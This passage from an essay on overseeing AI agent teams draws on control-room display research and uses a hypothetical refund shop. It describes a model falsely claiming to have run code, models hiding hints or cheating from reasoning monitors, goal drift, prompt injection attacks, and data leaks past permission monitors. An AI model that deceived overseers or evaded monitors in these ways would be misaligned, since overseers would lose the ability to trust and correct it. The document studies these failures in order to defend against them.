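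The spoken comments showed more benefit from the links. Both groups could tell that something was wrong, but the group with the links was better at finding which aircraft was responsible. Bijsterbosch found a significant difference in both kinds of traffic, and a larger one when the traffic was scattered. A later analysis by the Delft group found a significant difference only in the scattered traffic. So the benefit in scattered traffic is fairly believable for such a small experiment, but doubtful in the simpler traffic.

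Some of the people who found the fault still accepted the wrong advice because of how the simulator worked. Participants could steer an aircraft only after the automation had given advice about it, so many pressed a button just to get control and then did what they had already wanted to do. The accept button was also easier to reach. Approvals are therefore a poor measure of what an overseer believes. The same would be true in a refund shop where a manager has to approve a batch of payments before opening any of them.

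Participants who had the links also didn't always use them well. The quickest method was to click on the triangles next to the advised course and then check those aircraft against the map, but only three of the eight worked this out. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong advice. Others thought the error lay to one side of the aircraft's track, which would have made the advice inefficient but not dangerous. They accepted it, adjusted the course a little, and soon had to deal with the real conflict. The group with links tended to open more diagrams and take longer to answer, perhaps because they were checking more, but a controller may not have the extra time.

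This is close to overseeing an AI agent. An automated system proposes an action and will carry it out unless a person objects in time. The proposal looks sensible on the high-level display, but the evidence against it is one level down, in a source the system didn't use. The owner of the refund shop is in the same position when an agent proposes 720 payments and its own verdicts support all of them.

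But the automation at Delft was still working to keep aircraft apart, and its advice was wrong only because of its data, so correcting the position would have corrected the advice. If an agent's goal has changed, better data may only help it pursue the wrong goal. The faulty aircraft's error was also simple, unconcealed and the same throughout, whereas an agent can hide an error by writing a report that fits its actions. Finally, the radar was always right and the participants knew that the two sources could disagree, whereas an agent team has a reliable second source only if somebody has set one up.

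### What an overseer can measure in an agent team

An overseer could use five kinds of measurement, and they differ most in who can change them.

| Measurement | What it shows | Who can alter it | What it can miss in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own report | The agent's account of its work | The agent | A payment that it reports but never made |
| Reasoning text | Some of the plans and doubts that come before an action | The agent, as it writes | A motive that it leaves out |
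| Tool-call log | Each request to a tool, with its time and contents | Anyone who can write to the log | Whether the request had the intended effect |
| Outside record | What happened to the money or the message | The bank or other firm that keeps it | Why it happened |
| Sampled re-check | Whether a particular decision was right | The person or program that checks, and whoever supplies the evidence | Errors outside the sample |

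Reports are easy to collect and read, so overseers will be tempted to rely on them. Like the aircraft's broadcasts, they are usually right but depend entirely on the thing they describe. In 2025, Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, found an extreme case in which an early version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code on a laptop, although it had no laptop and no tool for running code. A log of its tool calls would have been empty, which would have exposed the false claim immediately.

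Reasoning text, which a language model writes before it answers or acts, looks more promising because it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but it can also omit things that influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows why reasoning with no sign of a problem is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

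Suspicious reasoning is much stronger evidence. In another 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. They then penalised the model during training for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With too much of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A shop that uses reasoning text as a measurement should therefore avoid training its agents to produce text that passes the monitor. It can investigate when the text looks suspicious, but shouldn't approve a payment merely because the text seems honest.

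Tool-call logs avoid most of this as long as the software that runs the agents writes them and the agents can't edit them. But the logs record what an agent asked for, which isn't always what happened. For example, a payment request might time out and still go through. The gap is bigger when an agent can run code, because the log may have a single entry for starting a script that then opens 3,000 customer records. To show that access, the order database would have to keep its own log of who opened which records.

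Outside records are the closest thing the shop has to radar. A bank statement shows how much money left the account, regardless of what the agents wrote, and a mail provider's log shows which customers received a message. These records are noisy too, mostly because of timing. A payment that an agent sends late on Friday may not reach the statement until Monday, so a check on Saturday finds a mismatch even though nothing is wrong. The shop can handle this better than a plant can, because late payments eventually arrive, while a flow meter that reads 2% too high keeps doing so. The shop can allow a difference for a few days and then require the sums to match to the cent.

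The shop still needs random re-checks to find invalid claims, but the re-checker also makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 630 payments are invalid and the shop re-checks 160 at random. The sample should contain two or three invalid payments. If the re-checker wrongly objects to 5% of valid claims, it will also flag about eight good ones. The owner then has about ten cases to look at, most of them false alarms. A person can manage that, but an automatic rule that stopped the team at the first objection would stop it almost every time.

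A re-check can also lose its independence without anyone noticing. A second copy of the checking agent's model may share its mistakes. A human reviewer who works from the agent's summary instead of the original documents isn't independent either, because the agent has chosen what the reviewer sees. The Delft participants had a separate map, and many still accepted advice that the map contradicted, so the reviewer should start from the original records before seeing the verdict.

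### Which constraints need a source the agents cannot write to

Finding an outside source for every entry in the hierarchy would take a lot of work, and one outside source per constraint may not be enough. For example, one constraint is that the money sent equals the money approved. The payment service records the money sent, and the agents can't change that record. But if the payment agent can edit the approvals, it can raise them by €2,400 afterwards, and the residual disappears. The agent might do this without being dishonest, because an orchestrator told it to clear up mismatches.

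A constraint can catch an agent's error only if that agent cannot make the constraint's two sides agree by changing a record. In this case, the database could lock each approval as soon as the checking agent enters it and give the payment agent read-only access. The two agents then check each other, provided that neither can use the other's access key.

A locked verdict can still be false, so the comparison has to continue. The money sent should match the approvals, and the approvals should match what the shop owes according to the purchase records. The agents need to read the purchase records but have no reason to write to them. The rule for redundancy is to follow each purpose through its constraints until it reaches a record the agents cannot write to. If it never reaches one, the monitor is only comparing the agents' statements with each other.

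Constraints along the way can use the agents' own data if a later check against an outside record would reveal any errors while the shop can still correct them. For example, a constraint can use the number of claims that the sorting agent passes to the checking agent. If the sorting agent loses some, the shop can find the missing claims by checking the customers' original emails, and can still pay them. The same goes for progress reports and time estimates.

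A payment to a stranger or a leak of customer data is hard to reverse, so a later check isn't enough. For money, the shop should compare each payment with a locked approval before sending it, then check the bank statement for any unapproved payments that got through. For data, it needs a log kept by the database itself and a limit on how many records an agent can open per claim. Permissions need the same protection, because an agent that can grant itself new access may be able to write to the records that every other check depends on.

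Some claims have no good source. The only evidence that a lamp arrived broken may be the customer's photograph, which the agents can't alter but the customer can fake. The monitor should mark the validity of such a claim as unmeasured instead of substituting the agent's verdict.

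## What human operators gain from seeing the hierarchy

Good measurements don't help much if the operator misses what they mean. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to notice more if the display showed the constraints at every level, especially during events nobody had planned for. Researchers have been testing this since the early 1990s, first with a small simulated plant and later with professional operators in realistic simulators.

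### Half a minute with two reservoirs

The earliest experiment used DURESS, the simulated plant with two reservoirs. As far as Vicente and Rasmussen knew, it was the first to compare a display based on the hierarchy with any other kind. One display showed only the component settings and the variables the operator has to keep on target. The other also showed functional information from the higher levels of the hierarchy.

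The participants watched the plant run for 25 to 30 seconds without operating it, said what state it was in, and tried to recall the final value of every variable. In some runs the plant worked normally, in others it had a single fault, and in random runs the readings broke the laws of physics. Some participants knew the relevant theory well and others were novices. Nobody received feedback, training in diagnosis or any hint about which faults to expect, because the experiment was meant to show how people reason without familiar cues.

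People diagnosed the plant's state better with the fuller display, but mainly if they knew the theory. This makes sense, because people can learn from an energy balance that doesn't add up only if they expect it to.

The memory test was meant to show why the display helped. People who diagnosed well also tended to remember the functional variables well, but their memory for physical variables, such as valve settings, did not correlate significantly with diagnosis. Memory was also worse on the random runs, although the display looked the same. Chess players similarly remember real positions much better than randomly placed pieces. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that at least part of the benefit came from the information itself rather than its appearance.

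The link between memory and diagnosis is weaker evidence than the diagnosis scores. Someone who understands the physics will probably remember the balances and also find the fault, even if remembering the balances doesn't help them find it. The fuller display also had an advantage in the memory test, because people using the other display had to recall functional values they had never seen.

The conditions also differed from those in a control room, where operators are highly trained and usually have more than half a minute. Vicente and Rasmussen planned to give novices long practice at running the plant to find out whether people who weren't experts in the theory would also benefit.

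### Six months of practice

Most of the early follow-up studies resembled that first experiment. Ham and Yoon, in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control*, list twelve earlier studies of ecological interfaces. Six used a version of DURESS, and nine tested only students.

Pawlak and Vicente (1996) had students operate DURESS II, an interactive version of the plant, and deal with faults as they occurred. Students with the ecological display detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately than students with the traditional one. According to Ham and Yoon's summary, the difference came from the students' strategies. The benefit therefore extended beyond experts making quick judgements about a plant they couldn't control.

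Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente then followed six people who operated DURESS II regularly for six months, three with each display. Their 1998 paper on what these people had learned reports that the ecological display could lead to a well-organised understanding of the plant and good performance, but only if people thought about what it showed. Those who just learned which action to take for each cue could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. With three people per display, it is hard to separate the effect of the display from differences between the people, but the finding fits the result of the first experiment, where the display also helped those who used it to reason.

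In Janzen and Vicente's (1998) study of attention, participants who often consulted the higher-level information controlled DURESS II better than those who relied mainly on physical information. People who already understood the plant may have found the higher levels more useful, so this doesn't prove that looking at those levels improved their control.

This gives the owner of the refund shop a reason not to assume that a good display will teach people how the operation works. Someone could check the claims balance every morning for six months, learn that green means fine, and still not know what to do when it turns red.

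### Professional operators at a petrochemical plant

*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) describes a more realistic test of three displays. Professional operators monitored a petrochemical process on an industrial simulator, diagnosed various events and responded to them. One group used the plant's existing displays, another used an ecological display based only on an analysis of the work domain, and a third used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks.

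Operators with the purely ecological display finished their trials faster and took fewer control actions than those with the existing displays. Operators with the combined display did too, and they also diagnosed faults better and got higher performance scores.

Fewer control actions are usually a good sign in a process plant, because each adjustment disturbs other parts of the process and may need correcting later. Operators who had given up would also take few actions, but they would be unlikely to finish sooner.

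The hierarchy's main claimed benefit is that it helps people diagnose faults, but in this study diagnosis improved only when the display also contained task information. Vicente and Rasmussen had already suggested in 1992 that a display might also show constraints from control tasks, operators' strategies and the limits of safe operation. *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues, 2007) describes combining several kinds of work analysis to design one display for a petrochemical process.

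Task information exists only for tasks somebody anticipated, so it can't replace the hierarchy when something new happens. But operators spend most of the day on familiar problems, and a display that makes them work out each one from mass and energy balances wastes effort. The refund shop could combine task information with the hierarchy by showing the difference between money approved and money sent, beside a short procedure for the usual causes, such as late bank records. If the procedure doesn't explain the difference, the owner can still reason from the balance.

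### Six crews at Halden

The test closest to the hierarchy's original purpose took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. For *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues put six licensed crews in a detailed simulator of their own nuclear plant, a 1,200 MW boiling water reactor. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

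Each of them used three kinds of display. The traditional displays were computer versions of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced displays kept the same diagrams of pipes and components, but process experts had added some graphics and small trend charts. The ecological displays were based on an analysis of the work domain. The advanced displays were a useful comparison, because operators might do better with any modern graphics. The ecological displays didn't cover every process, so operators using them sometimes had to go back to the traditional ones.

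The crews went through six scenarios. The plant's procedures were enough to resolve the problem in three of them, but in the other three the operators had to work out a solution. In each scenario, the crew monitored the plant for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the disturbance for 30 to 40 minutes. Experts had written an ideal solution to each scenario in advance, and one expert watched the operators and awarded points for how closely they followed it.

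Lau and colleagues then used the F statistic to test whether the choice of display had affected the scores. It compares the variation associated with the display to the variation that would be there anyway, so a value near 1 suggests no effect. The p-value is the probability of getting an F at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect.

| Question about the displays | F | p |
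|---|---|---|
| Did scores differ between displays overall? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Did the difference depend on whether procedures could solve the problem? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Did it depend on whether the first alarm had sounded? | 8.09 | Below 0.01 |
| Did it depend on the combination of the two? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

No display had an overall advantage. In scenarios that the procedures couldn't solve, operators with the ecological displays did markedly better before the first alarm (last row). In all other conditions, operators did about equally well with all three displays. The combined effect of display, scenario type and timing accounted for 12% of the variance in the scores.

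The benefit appeared while an unfamiliar problem was developing and before any alarm had drawn attention to it, which is close to what Rasmussen wanted from the hierarchy. But the theory also predicted that operators would handle the problem better after the alarm, and they didn't. Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons. Much of the work after an alarm is carrying out a plan, which needs less reasoning. The operators also used the same controls with all three displays, because nobody had designed new ones for the ecological displays.

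The experiment was small even for its field. Each operator faced only one unfamiliar problem with each display, so the evidence for the ecological displays comes from six people watching a simulator for five to ten minutes each. The p-value of 0.02 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The table has four tests, and if the displays made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one falling below the usual threshold of 0.05. Two of them did, but they mostly describe the same pattern, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

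These scores also include an adjustment for workload, which may distort the comparison between displays. Operators rated how difficult each period had been, and Lau and colleagues statistically removed the influence of those ratings to isolate problem solving. But the ratings seem to reflect the display as well as the scenario. Operators reported a lighter workload with the advanced and ecological displays than with the traditional ones, and one of the five questions asked directly about ambiguous displays and missing information. If a good display helps people partly by making the work easier, the adjustment removes some of the benefit the experiment was trying to measure. It could also exaggerate differences, depending on how workload and performance were related in each condition.

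The adjusted scores therefore estimate how the operators would have compared if they had all found the work equally hard. A plant manager deciding whether to buy the displays would also want to see the unadjusted comparison.

The events were "unanticipated" only in the sense that the operators had no procedure for them. The experimenters had chosen the events and written the solutions, which is unavoidable in a scored experiment. The expert who awarded the points could presumably see which display the operators were using, although Lau and colleagues cite earlier work in which such live ratings agreed well with simulator logs and video recordings.

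On the other hand, the operators had only about seven hours of training for the experiment and were already used to traditional displays at work. That should have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage, which makes the result before the alarm a little more persuasive. The study is encouraging evidence that licensed operators can detect unfamiliar problems earlier with ecological displays, but the finding needs repeating with more than six operators.

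### Information or graphics?

An ecological interface usually contains more functional information than a conventional one and presents it in carefully designed graphics. If people do better with it, either difference could be the reason. Ham and Yoon tried to separate the two by giving people the functional information without the elaborate graphics.

*The effects of presenting functionally abstracted information in fault diagnosis tasks* (Ham and Yoon, 2001) reports an early experiment with a simplified simulation of the system that turns a nuclear reactor's heat into electricity. Every display used the same plain bars and numbers. One group saw only the components and the plant's targets. Another also saw the processes those components carried out, such as the flow through each valve, which belong at the level of generalized function. A third saw mass and energy balances instead of the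 processes.

Both kinds of extra information helped people diagnose faults, but information about processes helped more than information about balances. Ham and Yoon think the most likely explanation is that the balances were too far from the components in the hierarchy. Someone who saw that a steam generator was losing mass still had to work out which flows were responsible, because the display skipped the level in between. It's also possible that diagnosing these faults didn't require much knowledge of the balances.

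Two more experiments tested whether the balances would help people who could already see the processes, and whether the arrangement of the display mattered. One group saw components and processes. Another also saw the balances, which the display marked as equal, too high or too low. A third group saw the same information as the second, but the display grouped each balance with the flows and levels that determined it.

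In the first of these experiments, twelve undergraduates diagnosed nine faults. Average diagnosis time was 220 seconds without balances, 140 with them, and 126 with balances and grouping. Individual times varied so much that these differences weren't statistically significant. The only significant difference was in how often the plant came close to a safety limit, which happened least with the grouped display.

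For the next experiment, Ham and Yoon made the grouping more explicit and the work much harder. Fifteen graduate students, five per display, had to bring several variables into a target range, keep them there, and diagnose a fault that appeared partway through. These were the average results for each problem:

| Measure | No balances | Balances | Balances, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 |
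| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 |
| Alarms for exceeding a safety limit | 89 | 44 | 25 |
| Automatic rescues from a very unsafe state | 1.23 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The groups did not differ significantly before the fault. After it, the balances cut the deviation almost in half, and grouping cut the remaining deviation by more than two thirds. Grouping also made diagnosis significantly faster, but the balances alone did not.

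Functional information can help people even when the display is plain, but it helps much more when they can see what it is connected to. Ham and Yoon also cite earlier work by Yoon and Hammer, in which extra information made diagnosis worse because it didn't fit the way people were reasoning. Adding a row of totals to the refund shop's display might therefore do very little. The €2,400 difference between money sent and money approved is much more useful when shown next to the 620 approvals and 668 payments that explain it.

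This doesn't fully separate information from appearance, because grouping is also a visual choice. Ham and Yoon (2000) point out in *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks* that grouping by purpose also put readings from the same part of the plant together. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the part-whole arrangement rather than the links between means and ends. The groups of participants were also tiny, and Ham and Yoon had revised the grouped display after a disappointing first attempt. But chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as those after the fault.

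These students had no experience with process control, yet they benefited from the functional information, unlike most of the novices in the first DURESS experiment. Training may explain the difference, since Ham and Yoon taught their participants for three to four hours and let them continue only after they showed they understood the principles.

### Physical laws and people's intentions

Almost all the evidence so far concerns water, heat and chemicals. Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed the wider literature in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*. They concluded that ecological interfaces have been remarkably successful in law-driven domains such as process control, but that researchers had "by and large" ignored intent-driven domains such as information search.

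That verdict on law-driven domains is more favorable than the Halden results alone would justify, but it covers many more studies, with displays that differ quite a lot. *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) found that 40% of the applications it reviewed didn't cite the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although Vicente and Rasmussen had based their design principles on it. A designer may follow a principle without citing it, but when a review concludes that ecological interfaces work, it isn't always clear which features the successful ones shared.

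*Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, 2015) discusses the lessons of concerns and misconceptions about the approach. An ecological display leaves a complicated system complicated, though it is easy to expect otherwise. Vicente and Rasmussen said so explicitly. They started from a principle of control theory, that controlling a complex system takes a complex controller, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with the complexity.

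Some evidence comes from outside process control. Ham and Yoon's list includes an experiment by Xu, Dainoff and Mark (1999), in which students searched linked documents for information about ergonomic design. The researchers made the functional structure of the topic visible, without elaborate graphics, to make complex searches easier. Searching documents is closer to an agent's work than process control is, but it is very different from judging whether someone else's work has served the right purpose.

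Physical constraints are easy to display because they apply at all times and everyone agrees on what counts as breaking them. Rules that depend on people's intentions are less definite. If an agent opens three old orders to check one claim, it may be investigating a suspicious customer or invading an honest customer's privacy, and the display would look the same either way.

The process-control experiments provide some support for showing the refund shop's owner a balance of approvals, payments and returns. None tested whether people would notice a privacy problem from a count of the records each agent opens.

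Many agent teams have even fewer law-driven constraints than the shop does. A team that writes a company's marketing plan has almost none apart from its budget. At the other extreme, a team that manages warehouse stock deals with physical goods that can't be in two places at once. The case for an ecological display is much stronger in the warehouse, even if both teams run on the same model.

### What agents demand of an overseer

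Anyone who supervises agents also has to cope with how much they write. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of five agents that had to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words. The log is as long as a research paper, so a person checking the answer would probably find it quicker to look up the birthplaces than to read it.

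*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agent systems make oversight harder than it needs to be. The same person often has to use the agent, approve its actions, judge whether its work is correct and foresee what might go wrong. After enough requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to them. The paper also cites a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that its code was correct if it passed the tests.

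The problem may get worse with time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of the work, and so are less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when it is nearly always right.

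*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from people who used AI to help with their own work. We can reasonably infer that supervising agents wears down the same skills, but that inference is weaker evidence than measuring the decline in overseers over several months. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise.

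A display based on the hierarchy could help operators cope with the volume of text. Passi and Singh recommend that developers show the cues a person needs in order to act, instead of showing everything, and constraints are good candidates for such cues. They observed an example in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on analyzing fruit fly videos. One task was to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, Ryo can see that something has gone wrong without reading any of the agent's code.

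This plot serves the same purpose for a fly as an ecological interface does for a power plant, and neither reveals an error that breaks a constraint it doesn't show. For example, some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0, and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this will attach every label to the wrong frame, but the two lines will still alternate and the plot will still look right.

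Another of the laboratory's tasks shows why the middle levels matter. An agent had to calculate how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. The researchers wanted the speed averaged for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for all the others. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. An overseer who looked only at the final number would have approved it. A plot with one line for each fly would have revealed the substitution, because all the lines would have been identical.

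Both examples come from a law-driven domain, since the flies' bodies set most of the constraints. They also depend on someone who knows flies. A manager who has never studied insects could look at Ryo's plot and see only two wavy lines. This is consistent with the first DURESS experiment, where functional information helped mainly the people who understood the theory.

### What the owner of the refund shop could do

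If overseers need to understand the work and supervising agents makes them forget it, a display alone can't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. The owner of the refund shop could decide a dozen claims by hand every week to stay familiar with how customers describe a broken lamp and what a false receipt looks like, neither of which a balance can show.

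Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. When the owner re-checks a claim, the software could hide the agent's verdict until the owner has entered one. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where people drift towards the first answer they see. It takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that force them to think for themselves. The owner would probably do it only for a small random sample of claims.

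In the Halden experiments, ecological displays helped people notice an unfamiliar problem but made no difference to how they dealt with it. This suggests that the owner will need separate help with responding, such as a control that pauses payments without stopping the rest of the team, and a procedure that says who may use it. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

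The display could also make approvals take less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch for review. For the shop, a batch of 100 payments could appear next to the approvals behind it and the remaining budget. Duplicates would be easier to see in such a batch than in 100 separate requests. The shop would still need random re-checks to find invalid claims.

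It is harder to say how long these benefits would last. The crews at Halden knew that something would happen and had to watch for only five to ten minutes before it did. The shop's owner may see balances that add up every day for four months. The study by Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente lasted longer than that, but its participants were running the plant themselves, which would have kept them involved. An overseer who mostly watches has a duller job, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. A small shop might not have anyone to rotate with, so software would have to do the routine watching and call the owner only when a constraint fails.

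## Automated monitors that compare an AI agent's actions with its goals

Software that monitors a team of AI agents needs a way to tell whether their actions still serve the owner's purposes. A means-ends hierarchy could provide this, but nobody appears to have published a monitor for language-model agents that explicitly uses one. Several existing designs contain parts of a hierarchy, so evidence about this approach has to come from them.

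Some older work on simpler agents came close. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011) describes a monitor that represents each agent by its position in a tree of plans. It compares the actual relations between agents with those that should hold in a working team. For instance, it can detect that two agents are following different plans when they should be following the same team plan. Like Rasmussen's approach, this starts from a healthy system instead of a list of faults. But the tree divides plans into smaller plans, and someone has to write it in advance. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) also relied on a plan to decide when to alert a person supervising a mixed team of people and machines. Language-model agents, by contrast, make up much of their plan as they go.

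### Measuring goal drift

Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Goal drift is narrower than drift from purpose, which can happen even when every agent follows its instructions.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift by having agents manage a simulated investment portfolio. Each agent was instructed to pursue a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, while a rival goal, such as profit, required different stocks. In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the rival goal. In others, it had to pursue the rival goal for a while and then switch back.

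The first drift score is φ_b − φ_e, where φ_b is the share of the budget the agent puts into the right stocks in an undisturbed run and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent keeps stocks it should have sold.

When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, the four models tested, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal reduced drift considerably. But agents still drifted when they had to switch goals, and they drifted more the longer they had spent on the temporary one. They also drifted more by failing to act than by acting. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost none of the wrong stocks after switching back but often failed to sell the ones it already had. A monitor that examines only what agents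 do would miss this, so the downward check from purposes to results is worth including.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

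These models are no longer current, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, agent teams often hand over unfinished work. The refund shop might use a cheap agent for the first thousand claims and a better one for the rest, and the better one could copy mistakes already in the file.

An overseer can also ask an agent what its goal is, which might seem easier. In the 2025 experiment, the goals that models stated agreed fairly well with their drift scores, but Menon and colleagues found several models that identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it. So, as with reasoning text, a worrying answer is more informative than a reassuring one.

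An agent can also drift by keeping its goal but applying it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates losing an intention from losing track of what it refers to. An agent in the shop might forget that it should pay only valid claims, or it might remember this and still pay the wrong customer. A statement of purpose helps with the first mistake, but catching the second requires matching each payment to its own approval.

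### Failures between agents

Both trading experiments tested a single agent with two clearly opposed goals. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines runs of seven multi-agent systems and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result.

The second version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* classed 37% of failures as arising between agents, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports 32.3% for the same category. These figures overstate the problems with handovers because the category includes cases where an agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. This mismatch was one of the most common failures, at 13.2%, according to Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026). In *Think Locally,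 Explain Globally*, withholding information from another agent, whether deliberately or accidentally, accounted for less than 1% of failures.

These are shares of the failures people found, so they don't measure the chance that a team will fail, but they can help designers decide where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups of failures to the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for finished work. *ToMAS* (2026) points out that misalignment between agents persists even when designers specify each agent's role, so better instructions alone are unlikely to be enough.

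A monitor also shouldn't raise an alarm at every mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question and reached a wrong answer. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to recover from or correct an error. But 91.2% of a sample of successful debates also contained at least one error. The difference was mostly in whether the errors lasted. A wrong way of framing the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Debating isn't the same as delegating, but a refund team will probably also make many small errors that it corrects by itself. For most small errors, an alarm is useful only if the error remains after the team has had a chance to fix it.

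### Does this action serve the request?

The design closest to an upward check comes from computer security. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or email so that an agent reads and obeys it. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an instruction helps with what the user asked for, whereas most defences try to recognise harmful instructions.

The Task Shield uses a language model to list the user's tasks. Whenever the agent proposes a step or a tool returns text, the model extracts any instructions from it. The model then gives each instruction i a score c_ij between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to user task j, and the scores are added to get C_i = Σ_j c_ij. If the total is zero, the Task Shield blocks the tool call or warns the agent, and reminds it of the user's tasks. Indirect help also counts, so if the user wants to book a meeting room, looking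 up which rooms are free gets a high score.

Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. On GPT-4o, the check reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of real tasks the agent completed during attacks from 50.08% to 69.79%. These results come from only one benchmark, one family of models and one trial per task. Jia and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the check could design an instruction to get past it.

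The Task Shield links actions to purposes, but the purposes are a flat list and no score can be negative. Suppose the checking agent tries to read a customer's entire order history. That might score 0.6 for checking the claim and 0 for protecting customer data, for a total of 0.6. The action would pass because the harm to privacy can't lower the score. The refund queue trick would also pass, because asking a customer for more evidence does help to decide a claim, and the problem only becomes visible two days later.

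Conditions on particular tools are stricter. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes an agent that tries to issue a refund and a monitor that blocks it because nobody has verified the return receipt. A program can check this without interpreting anything. It can also keep a running total across purchases and stop the agent from exceeding a budget. But the designer has to know which conditions matter, and a hierarchy could help the designer find them.

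### Permissions with a purpose attached

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) attaches a purpose to the authority that agents pass to each other. The user's request becomes a grant that specifies who holds it, its purpose, which kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times agents may delegate it. When an agent delegates, the new grant must stay within the limits of the old one. If the user cancels a grant, all the grants below it also stop working, so a forgotten agent can't keep acting under one of them.

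Purposes are labels arranged like folders on a computer. A grant for "refunds" could produce a grant for "refunds/checking" but not for "marketing". A program outside the language model checks the grant at each delegation and before each action that moves data. Each check takes about one or two microseconds.

In a test with hidden instructions, two small open models tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. It was guaranteed to, because each attack needed something outside the grant or used a cancelled grant. In a longer and more informative test, with conversations between agents, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and 9 of 45 with it.

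All nine leaks happened in a code-review task where the agent was supposed to post a public comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it ignores the content and amount of data. If such a monitor lets an agent send a harmless message through a public channel, it also lets the agent send a secret through that channel, because it cannot distinguish the two messages. The refund shop has a similar problem with any text it lets an agent send to customers.

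The first grant also has to be right. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

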